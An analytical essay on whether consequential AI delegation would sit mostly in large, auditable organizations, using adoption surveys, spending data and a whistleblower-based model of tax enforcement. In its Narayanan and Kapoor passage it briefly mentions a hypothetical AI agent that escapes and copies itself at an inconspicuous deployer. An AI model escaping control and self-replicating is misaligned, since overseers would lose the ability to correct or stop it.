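# Whether economically decisive AI delegation would concentrate in large, auditable organizations

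## What the claim says and what "decisive" can mean

AI delegation means handing a task or decision to an artificial intelligence (AI) system without a person deciding or checking each case. A bank that lets its software approve small loans unaided is delegating, but an analyst who asks a chatbot for a draft and then rewrites it is not. Some researchers expect delegation to spread until people have little influence over the economy and the state. Societies might respond by agreeing to limit it, but such limits work only where someone can check that they are followed. One view is that checking would not be very hard, because the delegation that matters will happen in large companies, banks, utilities and government departments, which already have auditors and regulators. The opposing view is that much of it could happen in small firms and households that nobody inspects, or that a few small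 but very capable actors could matter as much as the large organizations.

### Terms

AI adoption is broader than delegation. It covers any reported use of AI by an organization, even if the AI only assists, so adoption rates can be high even when there is very little delegation.

Delegation is also compatible with oversight. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish human-in-the-loop control, where a person approves every action, from two looser arrangements. In auditing, people assess a system before deployment or at intervals, and in monitoring, they follow it in operation and step in when it departs from expected behaviour. A company that audits its AI every quarter but lets it act without approval in each case has still delegated.

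A large, auditable organization is a body with enough staff, records and legal duties that outsiders can check what it does. Size and auditability usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A privately owned trading house can have a vast turnover and publish almost nothing, and a corner pharmacy has to let inspectors in. A small actor is a person, household or firm with few staff and little or no outside audit, whatever its revenue or assets. Five people who manage a billion dollars count as small if nobody outside examines them.

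Most people use AI through a provider, whose servers run the model and can log each request. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run the model themselves. A locally run agent is an AI system that runs on its user's own machine and takes actions such as placing orders or moving money. No model provider keeps a record of what it does, though a bank or supplier involved in a transaction may.

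### The worry behind the limits

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for limiting delegation. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation step by step, without a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that these systems serve people tolerably well, and they give two reasons. First, people steer the systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, the systems need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and can antagonize them only so much. Companies need workers, whose wages pay for much of what companies sell. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. They think observers underrate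 this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

Competition then pushes firms to replace people with AI, even if nobody decides that people should matter less. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, run it around the clock, and avoid the minimum wages and social security contributions that come with human staff. A company that insists on strict human oversight of its investments and supply chains may lose to one that gives up that oversight. Employers and workers who expect automation also stop investing in skills, which makes automation happen sooner.

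Losses in one system add to losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with oil-funded states that can do without broad taxation. In the end, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

The argument still applies if AI is intent-aligned, which is a goal of much safety research. Intent-aligned AI tries to do what its user or operator wants. But a purchasing agent that does exactly what its owner wants still takes over a buyer's job, including the judgement about what to buy and from whom. If this happens across an economy, the drift goes ahead even though every system works as requested.

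All this is reasoning about incentives, and no measured trend supports it yet. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, mobilize, fight over it and sometimes reverse course, and that AI will spread at different speeds under different regimes. He overstates a little when he describes the scenario as a slide without meaningful opposition, since Kulveit and colleagues devote a whole section to countermeasures. But an agreed limit on delegation is the kind of counter-pressure he has in mind, and the question of where to enforce it arises only if he is at least partly right.

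### What to measure and whom to limit

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of how much control over the economy humans have lost. These are AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, the amount of unsupervised AI spending, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. They also suggest measures for culture, such as the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and for politics, such as AI's role in legal processes and policy formation.

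The measures differ in where an investigator would need to look. Someone counting "major corporate decisions" would look at big firms, which have boards and minutes. Unsupervised spending also includes whatever a household's shopping agent or a sole trader's bidding software pays out, and a statistician who looked only at large companies would miss those payments.

Kulveit and colleagues list four kinds of limits: rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, bounds on AI autonomy in particular domains, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI-generated revenue. They expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value people give up by observing a limit, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and less scrupulous economies may overtake a country that holds back alone. They don't specify which organizations the limits should cover.

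### The concentration claim

The hopeful answer to that open question runs as follows.

1. Large organizations carry most of the economy's weight, in output, payroll, payments and assets.
2. Delegation follows that weight.
3. Outsiders can audit large organizations, including what their AI systems decide.
4. Limits on large organizations are therefore enough.

Large organizations' share of AI delegation can easily differ from their share of business. Suppose they do a share *s* of all business and delegate a fraction *a* of it, while everyone else delegates a fraction *b* of theirs. The large organizations' share of all delegation is then *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). If *s* is 60% and both groups delegate at the same rate, large organizations account for 60% of delegation. If everyone else delegates at twice the large organizations' rate, that figure drops to 43%, even though *s* is still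 60%.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The first is that activity will stay where it is once the limits take effect, and the second is that the delegation worth limiting is the bulk of it.

The claim is best treated as one that no named author holds, though several come close. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want American law to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models or their uses. Their example of a threshold is $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They defend this approach by analogy with banks and insurers, whose riskiness depends on how the whole firm operates from day to day, and add that a high threshold spares start-ups and saves regulators' limited attention. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025)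 explains that when capability came mainly from scale, regulators could find the leading developers by tracking computing power and energy.

That reasoning does not carry over directly to delegation. Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms in the United States that do it. But delegating a decision to a finished model can cost no more than a subscription, so the price does not keep small actors out.

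A Texas bill, HB 1709, looks more like the concentration claim in legal form. Legislators considered it seriously until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from companies that use AI in decisions that materially affect access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods, but it exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose it because it defined "decision" so broadly that even posting a job advertisement on social media might have counted. It is unclear from the exemption alone whether the drafters thought small delegations unimportant or merely wanted to spare small firms the paperwork.

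Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives some support to the claim on different grounds. They argue that AI spreads slowly into consequential tasks, that financial controls and safety rules already surround big decisions, and that races to cut corners end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. Their precedents include aviation and meatpacking. If they are right, the most serious delegations will pass through institutions that can refuse or inspect them. But they would make society resilient wherever harm arises rather than rely only on supervising large organizations. They concede that a control failure at "a relatively inconspicuous deployer" might cause a catastrophe, for instance if an AI agent escaped and copied itself, though they class that danger as speculative.

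### Two rival views

On the sum-of-small view, many minor delegations can add up to a major one. A single household that lets an agent choose its electricity tariff, or a single plumber who lets one set his prices, makes no real difference to a market, but ten million of them might determine how it behaves. Kulveit and colleagues' phrase "cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" fits this view, although they mean shifts in how whole systems operate and do not say that small actors must be behind them. Wide use alone does not make the sum large. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

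The capable-few view holds that a few small actors with strong AI could matter as much as large organizations. One reason is that firms can replicate AI labour cheaply, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, so a firm's headcount becomes a poor measure of how much it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason in a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They note that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organizations adopt technology, and they judge open-weight models to be only months behind the best closed ones. Their concern there is misuse, chiefly cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a small actor could also be law-abiding and simply very good at business.

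These views imply different remedies. If small delegations add up, an authority needs a cheap way to monitor millions of ordinary users, but it can miss many of them and still succeed. If a few small actors matter, it has to find those few, and it may fail if it misses even one.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "decisive", which can refer to three different things.

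An actor can be decisive by share, because it accounts for the largest part of all delegated activity; by pace, because its delegation forces competitors to follow or lose business; or by dependence, because much else stops working when its systems fail. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of the gloomier forecasts about AI but accept the mechanism behind pace. They expect that a firm whose staff approve every AI action will usually end up rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe rival.

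An invented industry shows how far these can diverge. Suppose builders in a country spend 10 billion a year on timber, bricks and fittings, and some merchants let AI quote, sell and reorder without human approval.

| Seller | Yearly sales | Share of sales delegated | Delegated sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three national chains | 6.0 billion | 25% | 1.50 billion |
| 4,000 independent yards | 3.9 billion | 10% | 0.39 billion |
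| One online merchant with 12 staff | 0.1 billion | 100% | 0.10 billion |

Measured by share, the chains are decisive, as the concentration claim describes, because they account for 75% of delegated sales. This could easily change. If the independent yards raised their delegation rate from 10% to 40%, their combined delegated sales would exceed the chains', and an inspector who visited only one yard would notice nothing unusual.

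The online merchant is decisive if "decisive" means setting the pace for competitors, even though it makes only 5% of delegated sales. It answers every enquiry within seconds and undercuts the chains by 8%. The chains still have a manager check most quotes, and they lose orders each week until they drop that check.

If "decisive" means that others depend on the actor, the decisive actor is a four-person software company that is not in the table. It maintains the product catalogue through which every merchant books its lorries. The company earns 2 million a year in fees and has recently let an agent write and release updates without review. One bad update would leave building sites across the country without bricks.

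Suppose the government requires firms with more than 250 employees to have a person approve every large quote. The rule would cover most of the delegated sales, but it wouldn't apply to the merchant that started the race or the company whose error could halt the trade. The merchant may gain customers as a result.

The claim does much better in a slightly different story, where the biggest chain starts the price war and owns the catalogue. Every meaning of "decisive" then picks out a company with auditors. Dependence in particular often points to very large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a frontier AI system that hundreds of millions of people and organizations use, where a single successful attack could make countless other systems fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a hypothetical in which one company's agent controls almost every consumer device.

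## How much economic activity and AI use sits in large organizations

The concentration claim assumes that large organizations account for most economic activity and that AI delegation is concentrated where that activity is. Official statistics can partly test both assumptions. American statistics on the first are plentiful, though some are old. On the second, most surveys record only whether a firm uses AI at all.

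### Jobs, pay and output

The US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy generally counts an independent business as small if it has fewer than 500 employees. By that rule, the country has 36.2 million small businesses and 21,041 large ones. In the table below, the small firms' shares come from the office's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), and the right-hand column gives the remainder, which is the large firms' share.

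| Measure | Firms with under 500 employees | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Private-sector employees | 45.9% | 54.1% |
| GDP | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| Private-sector payroll | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| Private-sector receipts | 35.0% | 65.0% |

Large firms lead on every measure, but the share held by smaller firms is too large to ignore. The lead is widest in sales and narrowest in headcount. Because large firms pay about a third more per employee than small firms do, payroll data support the concentration claim more strongly than job counts do.

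The GDP figure is an estimate for 2014, down from 48.0% in 1998, according to USAFacts' *What role do small businesses play in the economy* (2025). Small firms' share has probably fallen further since. Between 1997 and 2022, large businesses' revenue grew by 68.3% after inflation, and small businesses' by 30.6%.

Small firms' share of jobs also varies widely by industry. It is 18.8% in utilities and 26.8% in information, but 80.7% in construction and 83.2% in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. A rule for large employers would therefore cover most utility workers but only about a fifth of construction workers. This fits the concentration claim fairly well, since its supporters have industries like utilities in mind rather than construction.

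Most of these shares cover only the private sector. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Allen 2026), lists state and local government among the five largest American sectors by both output and employment. Counting public bodies as large organizations would raise large organizations' share of the total, while including households' unpaid shopping and budgeting, which none of these figures cover, would lower it.

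American weights also don't apply in every country. The European Union defines small and medium-sized firms as those with fewer than 250 employees, so its figures for them are not directly comparable with American ones. In poorer countries, many people work on family farms, in unregistered businesses or in casual jobs. Large organizations account for less of the work there, and business surveys miss much of the rest.

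### Which firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the past two weeks as part of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% reported using AI, compared with 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% of those with four or fewer. Over those months, AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

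Adoption has risen since then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 and found adoption rates of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for 100 to 249, 27.9% for 50 to 99 and 23.8% for 20 to 49. Below 20 employees, adoption varies little with size, though the smallest firms have a slightly higher rate. It is 22.1% for firms with 10 to 19 employees, 21.1% for five to nine and 23.3% for one to four. This may be because young firms tend to be small, and Allen cites research that found young firms to be active users of AI.

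Willison's 40.7% is a twelve-week average, so it is not strictly comparable with the Bureau's 37%. But the rate for firms of all sizes also rose, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. After an executive order, the Bureau then reworded its question to ask about "Super Intelligence" and got 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November.

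An earlier change of wording affected the numbers far more. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI in any business function. About 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by the following February. Most of that increase probably comes from the change in wording, so treating the two series as one would probably overstate how much AI adoption grew among large firms.

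A large firm is also more likely to answer yes when a survey asks whether it uses AI. It has more departments and people, so there is a better chance that someone uses AI, even if the effect on the business is slight. Allen makes this point about surveys, and it applies more strongly to job advertisements, because a company with thousands of postings has thousands of chances to mention AI. Indeed's Hiring Lab ranked firms by how many postings they had on the site and found that 49.9% of the largest 1% mentioned AI in their postings during 2025, compared with 1.3% of the smallest third.

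Estimates of overall AI adoption depend heavily on who is surveyed. In November 2025 the Atlanta Fed surveyed 1,032 business executives, whose answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. In a survey of individuals that same month, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Allen attributes much of the gap between the executives' figure and the Census Bureau's 18% to sampling. Firms with at least 250 employees supplied 27.4% of the responses in the executives' survey and 2.2% in the Bureau's. The executives' figure also weights firms by employment.

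But weighting can't be the main explanation for the gap between 18% and 78%. When Census Bureau researchers weighted the Bureau's own survey by employment, so that each firm counted in proportion to its staff, the rate rose only to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Allen suggests several other causes, including that executives may feel pressure to report AI use and that the Bureau's respondents may take the question to mean substantial use. Larger firms report more AI use in both surveys, so that pattern looks more reliable than either survey's overall adoption rate.

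### From adoption to delegation

The 32% comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), Census Bureau working paper CES-26-25, which also has the best American evidence on what firms do with AI once they have it. The paper uses extra questions that the Bureau attached to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, but the response rate was only about 10%, and firms that replied may differ from those that didn't. The survey leaves out farms and businesses without employees.

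In that period, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The share was 50% to 60% among large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

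Of the 18% of American firms that use AI, 66% relied on it solely to augment tasks, meaning it helped people with work they went on doing. That leaves about 6% of all American firms using AI to replace existing tasks or take on new ones. Among the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had done so for only a small number, which implies that fewer than 2% of all firms have replaced more than a few.

These figures still don't measure delegation. An owner may say that AI "augments" her work when it sorts the incoming mail and discards half of it unread. Another may have replaced a task with AI but still check every result. A chatbot that answers customers at midnight, when nobody used to answer them, acts on its own without replacing any earlier work.

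Formal adoption of AI can also differ from workers' actual use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment, and both figures are higher than the corresponding rates for use in a business function. Some firms had workers using AI without formal adoption, and others had adopted it without workers using it in their tasks. The pattern is similar in Germany, where *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of employees used AI tools but only 20% did so frequently, based on a representative survey of nearly 10,000. It distinguishes use that employers introduce from use that employees start themselves. Even an accurate list of a company's approved AI systems may therefore omit much of its employees' AI use.

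How a firm uses AI probably matters. The Census researchers found that employment decreases were associated with using AI in many business functions and with investing in changes to operations. After controlling for those two factors, they found no significant link between workers' own AI use and job cuts. Only 2% of AI-using firms had cuts, so this evidence is weak. Still, it fits the idea that serious delegation requires a firm to rebuild some of its processes, and that widespread chatbot use by employees isn't enough.

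Such rebuilding was uncommon in 2025, even among the biggest American companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) draws on the annual reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which the law forbids materially false or misleading statements. It classifies 11% of companies as having integrated AI deeply into their business processes and a further 10% as using it to produce goods or deliver services. Technology companies made up two thirds of the first group. Almost four fifths of the companies in the index, all of them large and heavily audited, were in neither group.

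Executives' accounts are consistent with this. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Small firms have a similar gap between having AI and depending on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% of the firms in one small-business programme had fully integrated AI into core operations.

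Usage records are harder to embellish than survey answers. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examines AI use by customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider. Their use of tokens, the small units of text by which providers meter their models, follows the same weekly pattern as card spending in general. It is steady on working days and drops sharply on weekends, and weekend use is not rising. If agents were working around the clock, token use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity, and weekend use would be growing.

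This is good evidence against large numbers of agents that run day and night without direction, but weaker evidence against delegation, because delegated work can follow the working week even if no employee ever looks at a decision. Software that approves loans on its own is busy when people apply for loans, and an agent that reorders stock is busy when shops sell things.

Use of AI agents is uneven so far. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, OpenAI's agent for multi-step software work, in the previous 28 days, and that use was broader among organizations. At OpenAI itself, Codex produced more than 99% of the output tokens that staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT. But some programmers check everything Codex writes, so these figures are only a rough upper limit on how much work is delegated to it.

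Adoption figures can also miss delegation. A florist who lets an advertising platform bid for her automatically, or a landlord whose letting website sets the rent, has handed a decision to software that may well use AI. Either might not think of this when a survey asks whether the business uses AI. Small firms probably make this omission more often, because they buy their software ready-made and have nobody whose job is to know what it contains.

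### Spending and tokens

A company that pays for one AI subscription and a company that runs its call centre on AI both count as adopters, but their spending gives some idea of the difference. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked American executives in March 2026 what their firms spent on AI, including hardware, training and IT support. The employment-weighted average was $1,358 per employee in 2025, and the executives expected it to reach $2,068 in 2026. More than half of the firms planned to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

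Barrero and colleagues say that the largest investments come from larger firms and from knowledge-intensive sectors. This partly supports the concentration claim, but larger firms would invest more in total even if they spent no more per employee than smaller ones. Spending also varies widely by industry. Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, compared with nearly $900 for manufacturers.

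Fortune (2026), reporting on data from Ramp, says that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled*, the company picks out this group by AI spending *per employee*, among more than 70,000 American businesses that use its cards and bill payments. The top 1% spent $7,450 per employee per month, the top tenth $611 and the median firm $11.38. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that spending is concentrated in the largest firms, since the top group could easily include a software start-up with 15 people and leave out an insurer with 40,000.

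The Ramp figure shows that a few firms do most of the buying, but it doesn't show how many people those firms employ or whether anyone audits them. If they were mostly start-ups, the figure would count against the claim that AI delegation would concentrate in large, auditable organizations.

Records from OpenAI's business customers suggest that larger companies may use AI less per employee. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for whole workplaces, to financial data on American public companies. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to have the product, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. Among companies that had it, though, those with more employees had fewer messages, active users and output tokens per employee.

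Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this is partly a mechanical effect of scale. A firm with 50,000 staff includes many drivers, cleaners and shop assistants who have no account. They also warn that public companies are larger than most businesses, so the pattern might not hold for a firm of 20 people. Nearly all of the use was conversational, not agentic, so the study is better evidence of how much people chat with AI than of how much work they delegate to it.

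Spending is also an imperfect measure of AI use because token prices change. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the effective price of a million tokens at $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, a fall of 41%. A firm could have bought 50% more tokens in September than in March and still paid less. A locally run agent generates no token bill, so a firm that relied on one might appear in spending data to use no AI.

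### Estimating large firms' share

These figures are enough for a rough estimate. The earlier formula for large organizations' share of delegation used the fraction of business that each group delegates. That fraction can be split into adoption, meaning the share of firms that use AI, and intensity, meaning the share of its business that an adopting firm delegates. With *W*, *A* and *I* for large firms' economic weight, adoption and intensity, and *w*, *a* and *i* for small firms', the formula becomes:

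Large firms' share = (*W* × *A* × *I*) / (*W* × *A* × *I* + *w* × *a* × *i*)

If large and small firms delegate with equal intensity, the intensity terms *I* and *i* cancel, and each group's share of delegation depends only on its GDP weight and adoption rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.565 × 0.37 = 0.209 for large firms and 0.435 × 0.20 = 0.087 for small ones, so large firms account for about 71% of delegation.

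No survey measures intensity by firm size, but small firms would equal large firms' share if small adopters delegated about 2.4 times as much of their business as large adopters did (0.209 / 0.087), for example 24% compared with 10%. With payroll weights of 0.613 for large firms and 0.387 for small ones, large firms' share at equal intensity rises to 75% and the break-even ratio to about 2.9. With employment weights, the ratio is 2.2.

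The estimate has several faults. Its weights divide firms at 500 employees, but the 37% is for firms with 250 or more. The 20% roughly fits the very smallest firms, but the estimate also applies it to firms with, say, 150 employees, which are much more likely to use AI. It also leaves out governments and households.

Allen's note can be used to correct the mismatch because it breaks down American employment into size bands close to those in the Census survey. The adoption rates below are Willison's averages to October 2026. The rate for the bottom band is a simple average of the four Census groups it contains.

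| Employees | Share of employment | AI adoption | Share × adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 or more | 56.2% | 40.7% | 22.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 9.7% | 33.5% | 3.2% |
| 50 to 99 | 7.6% | 27.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 to 49 | 26.6% | 22.6% | 6.0% |

The last column adds up to about 34%, reasonably close to the employment-weighted 32% found in Census research some months earlier. With mid-sized firms counted properly, firms with 250 or more employees have 67% of the total at equal intensity, and the break-even ratio drops to 2.0. This noticeably reduces the concentration claim's margin.

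Other corrections would instead raise large organizations' share. The table treats all firms with at least 250 employees alike, but the biggest of them adopt most. In information, finance and professional services, the adoption rate for very large firms rises from 50%–60% to 60%–70% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Including public bodies would also raise the share. Including the 29.8 million businesses without employees, which neither the employment figures nor the Census survey covers, would lower it somewhat.

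The result then depends heavily on how intensively each group delegates. If large adopters delegated twice as intensively as small ones, their share would be 80%. If small adopters delegated twice as intensively as large ones, the two groups would have equal shares, and at three times the intensity small firms would have 60%. Spending per employee differs fourteenfold between the top tenth of firms and the median firm, so a twofold or threefold difference is not extreme for individual firms. It would be large for an average across millions of small firms, most of which seem to spend very little.

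The indirect evidence on whether large or small firms delegate more intensively to AI is mixed. OpenAI's customer records show larger public companies using less per employee. But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found that larger companies expect to cut staff because of AI while smaller firms expect modest gains in headcount, which suggests that larger companies intend to use AI more to replace staff. Two thirds seems a fair guess for large firms' share of AI delegation in the United States today, although the total amount delegated is rather small.

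That share is likely to shrink if adoption keeps spreading and intensity stays equal, because part of large firms' lead comes from having adopted sooner. Once every firm uses AI, *A* and *a* are both 100% and cancel, so large firms' share falls to their share of the economy, which is 56.5% by GDP or 61.3% by payroll. Small firms would then need to delegate only 1.3 or 1.6 times as intensively as large firms to match their total. Ramp describes business adoption as rapidly approaching 100% and has changed its index to track spending per employee instead.

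## Why large organizations are easier to audit, and how automation could change that

If large firms do about two thirds of AI delegation, limits on those firms could cover most of it, but only if outsiders can find out what the firms do. Auditors alone don't guarantee that, because a company can prepare false books for them. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) explains why a large company has difficulty falsifying its books, and the explanation depends more on the company's employees than on its auditors.

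They ask why most people in rich countries pay their taxes, when audits are so rare and fines so modest that a calculating taxpayer ought to cheat. Part of the answer is third-party reporting, in which someone other than the person being checked, such as an employer, bank or platform, reports to an authority. People hide far more of the income that nobody else reports. But an employer and its staff could agree on a false figure and share the tax they save, so something must usually stop them.

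### The model

In the model by Kleven and colleagues, a firm has *N* employees. Employee *n* earns a wage wₙ, the firm and the employee both report a wage w̄ₙ, and the government takes a share τ of the reported wage. If the government discovers the true wage, it collects the evaded tax plus a fine of θ times that tax. Kleven and colleagues assume that the government discovers cheating only if someone inside the firm reveals its true records, after which an audit uncovers everything.

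A large firm can't easily do without written records. A family shop can trade in cash and write little down, but a firm with hundreds of staff needs payroll lists and accounts of what it buys and sells, and many of its employees work with these records. It may keep a false set of books for the tax office, but it still needs the true set to run the business.

If all employees could bind themselves never to talk, they would report zero wages and pay no tax. In practice people quarrel with their employer, a new recruit has scruples, or somebody shows an inspector the wrong file. Let ε be the probability that any one employee reveals the true records, independently of the others. The secret then survives with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, and an employee who under-reports can expect to keep:

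yₙ = wₙ − τw̄ₙ − [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ] × τ(1 + θ)(wₙ − w̄ₙ)

The last term is the expected cost of discovery. Hiding another dollar of wages saves τ for certain and costs τ(1 + θ) if the truth comes out, so honest reporting is the better choice when:

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ θ / (1 + θ)

The left side shrinks as the firm grows while the right side stays the same, so for any positive ε and θ there is a size above which cheating doesn't pay. If ε is 1% and the fine is half the evaded tax, the threshold is 110 employees. Cutting the fine to a fifth of the evaded tax raises the threshold only to 179. Low fines and few audits are enough to deter large firms because their own staff make discovery likely.

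Kleven and colleagues also consider what happens if the government pays whistleblowers a share δ of what it recovers. No firm with more than 1/δ employees can then sustain evasion, because each employee's share of the gains shrinks as the workforce grows, while the reward remains a fixed share of the total. The US tax authority pays 15% to 30% in cases worth over $2 million, and at 15% even a firm with seven employees would be too large to sustain evasion. Kleven and colleagues don't take such small numbers literally, since the reward must also outweigh the risk of losing a job and falling out with coworkers.

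A firm can weaken the mechanism by letting fewer people know about the cheating. If employees know only whether their own pay was misreported, even a huge firm can safely hide the pay of a limited number of top earners. Kleven and colleagues think much corporate tax evasion works like this, through illegal shelters that only a few accountants understand. The public's protection therefore depends on how many people know, which may be far fewer than the firm employs.

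### Evidence on size and cheating

The Danish tax agency audited 1,650 randomly chosen firms in 2007. Detected evasion was 4.7% of revenue among firms without employees and fell steeply as the number of employees rose. The true gap between small and large firms is probably wider, because auditors miss more evasion in small cash businesses.

Comparisons between countries show the same pattern. Across 59 countries, tax revenue was about 3.3 percentage points of GDP higher for each additional ten percentage points of the workforce in firms with ten or more employees. Kleven and colleagues also followed 14 rich countries over a century or more, and found that tax revenue was typically below 10% of GDP until about a hundred years ago and later levelled off at 35% to 50%. All of the growth came from taxes that rely on third-party information, such as income, payroll and value-added taxes, while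 older taxes such as customs duties and property taxes didn't grow relative to GDP.

The international figures are weak evidence for the mechanism, since countries with big firms also tend to have more banks and better-run tax offices. The Danish audits are stronger evidence because one agency picked the firms at random. But large Danish firms also have more lenders and trading partners than small ones, and Kleven and colleagues concede that further work would have to separate their effects from that of employees' knowledge. It seems safe to conclude that size makes cheating harder, but it is less certain that the main reason is that employees might reveal it.

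*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) gives some direct evidence that staff matter. In at least 90% of its cases, the whistleblower worked for the organization that did wrong, and in at least 87% the motive seemed at least partly moral. But employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases, which gives others a reason to keep quiet. The study also covers only people who spoke up, so it can't show how many stayed silent.

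### When AI replaces the witnesses

The model's central idea also applies to secrets unrelated to tax. If each of *n* informed employees reveals a secret with probability *e*, the secret stays hidden with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table uses an illustrative *e* of 1%.

| Informed employees | Chance that the secret survives |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | Under 1% |

Suppose the law requires a person to approve every large loan, and a bank secretly lets AI approve them. If 500 people in its lending department know, the secret is almost certain to come out. If AI has replaced most of the department and only 20 people who know remain, the chance that it stays secret is 82%. Delegating work to AI can therefore make illegal delegation harder for audits to detect, even though the bank may have as many customers, assets and auditors as before.

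This extends the model of Kleven and colleagues, who make no such claim about AI. They come closest in a footnote, where they wonder whether automatic tax withholding might weaken their mechanism, because employees may no longer know what their employer reports. Their account of economic development assumes that better technology raises the most productive firm size. AI could lower it if it lets a firm produce more with fewer people.

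The extension also affects the cost of enforcement, because a government could no longer rely on low fines and rare audits. By the honesty condition above, the fine for a firm with 20 informed employees would need to be about 4.5 times the evaded sum, compared with half the evaded sum for a firm with 110. If the fine stayed at half, inspectors would need a 59% chance of catching the smaller firm without help from its staff.

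AI may also give firms more reason to stay small. In the version with rewards, a firm that wants to cheat has to keep its workforce below 1/δ, which means giving up the productivity of a larger organization. With AI, it would lose less productivity by staying small.

The 82% figure depends on its assumptions. If each of the 20 people has a 1% chance per year of revealing the secret, it has only a 13% chance of lasting ten years. Automation can also cut headcount without much reducing the number of people who know, for instance if AI replaces call-centre staff who never saw the loan files. And employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. If they all fear the same boss, a company of 500 may keep a secret far longer than the formula implies, and automation would then remove only a weak check.

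Job cuts also create potential witnesses, because someone who has just lost a job has less reason to protect the employer. Kleven and colleagues mention that Japan makes use of this. Laid-off workers there can claim unemployment benefit even if their employer never paid the contributions, and their claims lead officials to the evaders. But this helps only while firms are shedding staff, since a company that starts with 20 people and a lot of software has no former loan officers who could report it.

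Inspectors can also detect some breaches from staffing and workload figures. Suppose the bank approves 100,000 loans a month with 20 loan officers, each working 160 hours. They would have less than two minutes per loan, and an inspector who knew only the payroll and the loan count could see that nobody was reading the applications. This check works for rules that require a lot of human labour, but it wouldn't expose a bank that must have a person make only 50 decisions a month and lets AI make those too.

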